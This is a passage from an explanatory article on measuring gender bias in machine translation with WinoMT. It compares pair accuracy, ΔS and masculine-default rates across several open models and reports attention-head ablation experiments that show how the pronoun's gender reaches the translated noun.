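Only the right column can separate the masculine default from the stereotype, because the two predict opposite errors for a nurse. In that column, errors that fit the default were two and a half times as common as errors that fit the stereotype. Llama 2's ΔS of 24.7 doesn't show this, and on its own would suggest a system that mainly stereotypes.

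For some systems, MPA adds very little to the four accuracies for men and women in each type of occupation. Suppose that, within each type, getting one sentence of a pair right made the other neither more nor less likely to be right. Multiplying the accuracies would then give an MPA of 38.5% for mBART and 36.8% for TowerInstruct, almost exactly the observed values. For Llama 2 and OPUS-MT, the same calculation gives 18.3% and 13.6%, well above the observed 13.1% and 6.1%. These two systems produced some masculine and some feminine nouns but tended to repeat the same gender within a pair, which can be seen only by scoring the pairs together.

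### Prior bias: the same sentences with "they"

A failed pair shows that the pronoun had too little effect, but not what the system would have done without a gendered pronoun. Manna and colleagues therefore made a neutral version of WinoMT. They replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and adjusted the verbs, so that a developer visits a hairdresser because "they needed to cut their hair". The prior bias is the split between masculine and feminine nouns in the translations, leaving out outputs whose gender is unknown. No translation counts as wrong, because the English no longer specifies a gender.

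Llama 2 used the masculine for 85.3% of these people, TowerBase for 85.6% and TowerInstruct for 75.2%. A system guessing purely by stereotype would use it for about 50%, since half of the matched sentences are about female-stereotyped occupations. To reach 85.3%, Llama 2 must have used the masculine for at least 70% of the people in those occupations, assuming that unknown outputs were equally common for both types of occupation.

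TowerInstruct is the most useful case for judging ΔS because it shows a large improvement that ΔS did not reflect. Its developers trained Llama 2 further to produce TowerBase, then applied instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses.

| English–Italian | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women (%) | 23.3 | 22.6 | 52.0 |
| Accuracy for men (%) | 80.8 | 78.4 | 72.9 |
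| MPA (%) | 13.1 | 12.3 | 36.7 |
| Masculine with "they" (%) | 85.3 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| ΔS | 24.7 | 28.6 | 26.2 |

The further training changed little, and the fall in MPA from 13.1% to 12.3% could be due to chance. Instruction tuning more than doubled the accuracy for women and tripled MPA, but TowerInstruct's ΔS is slightly larger than Llama 2's.

The share of pairs in which only the "he" sentence was translated correctly fell from 83% with Llama 2 to 50% with TowerInstruct in male-stereotyped occupations, and from 51% to 21% in female-stereotyped ones. These declines of about 33 and 30 points have opposite effects on ΔS and nearly cancel. Accuracy with "he" in female-stereotyped occupations also fell, from 70.2% to 58.4%, so TowerInstruct translated more men in jobs such as housekeeper as women.

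### A strong default with a high MPA

In March 2026 it looked as though a system had to weaken its masculine default to follow the pronoun better. The study from November 2026 shows that it doesn't. Manna and colleagues extended the test to three more target languages and added Gemma 2, an open model from Google, with two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. (Their results for Llama 2 and TowerInstruct differ slightly from those in the March study.)

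| Model | MPA, Italian (%) | MPA, French (%) | MPA, German (%) | MPA, Spanish (%) | Masculine with "they", Italian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 85.8 |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3 | 37.9 | 46.5 | 43.6 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 20.4 | 85.7 |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2 | 55.8 | 68.1 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| TowerPlus | 64.3 | 70.5 | 79.9 | 87.0 | 89.1 |

TowerPlus got six times as many Italian pairs right as Gemma 2, although TowerPlus had a slightly stronger preference for the masculine when there was no gender cue. A developer who compared systems only on this preference, their prior bias, would choose TowerInstruct, which got about half as many Italian pairs right as TowerPlus. Prior bias is therefore a poor substitute for MPA, and MPA doesn't measure how a system treats people of unspecified gender.

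The share of correct pairs about female-stereotyped occupations also fell, from 87.0% for Gemma 2 in Spanish to 44.0% for TowerPlus in Italian. If male- and female-stereotyped pairs are equally common, TowerPlus followed the pronoun in about 72% of the male-stereotyped pairs and 57% of the female-stereotyped ones. The paper doesn't explain this reversal, but Italian nouns like *governante*, which have no good masculine equivalent, may account for some of it.

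The November study doesn't report accuracies for the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets, so ΔS for its newer models is unknown. MPA does limit how large it can be (35.7 points for TowerPlus in Italian).

### How the pronoun reaches the noun

All of these systems are Transformers, networks that represent each word by mixing in information from other words. Components called attention heads set the weight each word gets in that mixture. If a head gives the pronoun a large weight while the model is processing or writing "librarian", that head may be carrying the information about gender.

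In the 2025 study, Manna and colleagues looked at attention heads in the part of each system that processes the English sentence. The sentences average 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word a weight of about 0.08. In OPUS-MT, only one head, in an early layer, clearly exceeded this weight. In NLLB-200 and mBART, which got far more pairs right, several heads in later layers exceeded it. Attention to "she" was generally stronger and more concentrated than attention to "he", as one might expect if only "she" has to override a masculine default.

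The March 2026 study gives good reason to interpret such weights cautiously. In one of the most responsive heads, average attention to the feminine pronoun was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with TowerBase, whose translations were no better than Llama 2's. Manna and colleagues suggest that TowerBase had learned to detect the pronoun, but that only instruction tuning taught it to use the pronoun. The figures are equally consistent with attention being a weak guide to what determines the noun, and both papers note that their attention results are only correlations.

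An experiment can test this by disabling the heads. Manna and colleagues ranked each model's heads by their attention to the pronoun and set the output of the top ones to zero. They then compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as *il* and *la*, in pairs that the model had originally translated correctly. For Italian, the preferred gender switched in the following share of cases:

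| Model | Heads disabled | Switched with "she" (%) | Switched with "he" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3 | 9.5 |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6 | 8.2 |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2 | 0.6 |

Disabling up to 20 randomly chosen heads barely changed the probabilities. This is causal evidence that the selected heads help turn *il* into *la*, and that without them the models tend to fall back on the masculine. It doesn't show that the models never use "he", because if the default already favored a masculine noun, the noun would stay masculine even without information from the pronoun.

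Information about the pronoun also reaches the translation by routes other than these heads. TowerPlus kept the feminine article in nearly three-quarters of cases, despite having the strongest masculine default of the three models. The method selects only heads that attend directly to the pronoun, so it misses heads that receive the information through other words. The experiment covers only Italian, French and Spanish, which are closely related.

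A model that follows the pronoun may still associate occupations with gender. With its heads disabled, GemmaX2 switched to the masculine for 31.3% of the women in female-stereotyped occupations but 69.8% of those in male-stereotyped ones. The association was evidently still there, and the pronoun had been overriding it. TowerPlus switched at nearly the same rate for both groups, 28.8% and 26.1%, which looks more like a masculine default.

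### What a pair score misses

Every failed pair counts the same in MPA, regardless of how the system failed. A system that makes every mechanic and every nurse masculine gets 0%, and so does one that follows every stereotype. When a system scores higher, MPA still doesn't show whether most of its failures come from defaulting to the masculine or from following stereotypes, so papers should publish the four accuracies alongside it.

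Unknown outputs also lower MPA more than accuracy, because a single one makes the whole pair count as wrong. At TowerInstruct's rate of 12.8%, a perfectly faithful translator would score between 74.4% and 87.2% on MPA, depending on how often both outputs in a pair were unknown.

A translator could score 100% without working out whom the pronoun refers to, by giving everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender. Naik and colleagues saw signs of this in their fine-tuned systems. The March 2026 study found some evidence that its three models don't do this. In their two most responsive heads, attention to the pronoun was at most 0.04 when the model was writing the noun for the other person. Scoring that person's gender as well would test this more directly.

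The rest of the translation may change with the pronoun too. Currey and colleagues found that, across three commercial systems, BLEU averaged 9.6 points higher for the masculine versions of their Wikipedia sentences than for the feminine versions. Wrong gender endings account for part of that gap, but a German speaker who checked the sentences with the largest differences found that most also differed in places unrelated to gender. For example, one of the study's own systems translated a sentence about someone who "wanted my mother back" into German as one about someone who had taken care of their mother. With "father", the German stayed closer to the original. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* found mostly small and statistically insignificant differences in a similar comparison, but its translations were into Basque, where a person's gender rarely affects the grammar.

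WinoMT pairs also keep the cue and the occupation in one sentence. Currey and colleagues tested the same commercial systems on passages in which only an earlier sentence reveals the person's gender. Human judges accepted the gender in 50.5% to 61.3% of the translations, depending on the system and language. Ignoring the cue would have given about 50%.

The pairs contain only "he" and "she", so they can't test whether a system preserves the gender of a non-binary person. The neutral sentences don't test this either, because prior bias counts only masculine and feminine nouns. The calculation would exclude a translation that avoided gender altogether.

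Finally, all this evidence comes from small models. The language models have 7 or 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the version of NLLB-200 has 600 million. Manna and colleagues chose these sizes partly because of limited computing power. They note that the translation models perform comparably to leading closed systems on standard translation tests, but that doesn't guarantee similar results on gender. For ChatGPT, the papers include only single examples. Measuring MPA for the leading models of late 2026 would take only about 3,200 short translations per language.
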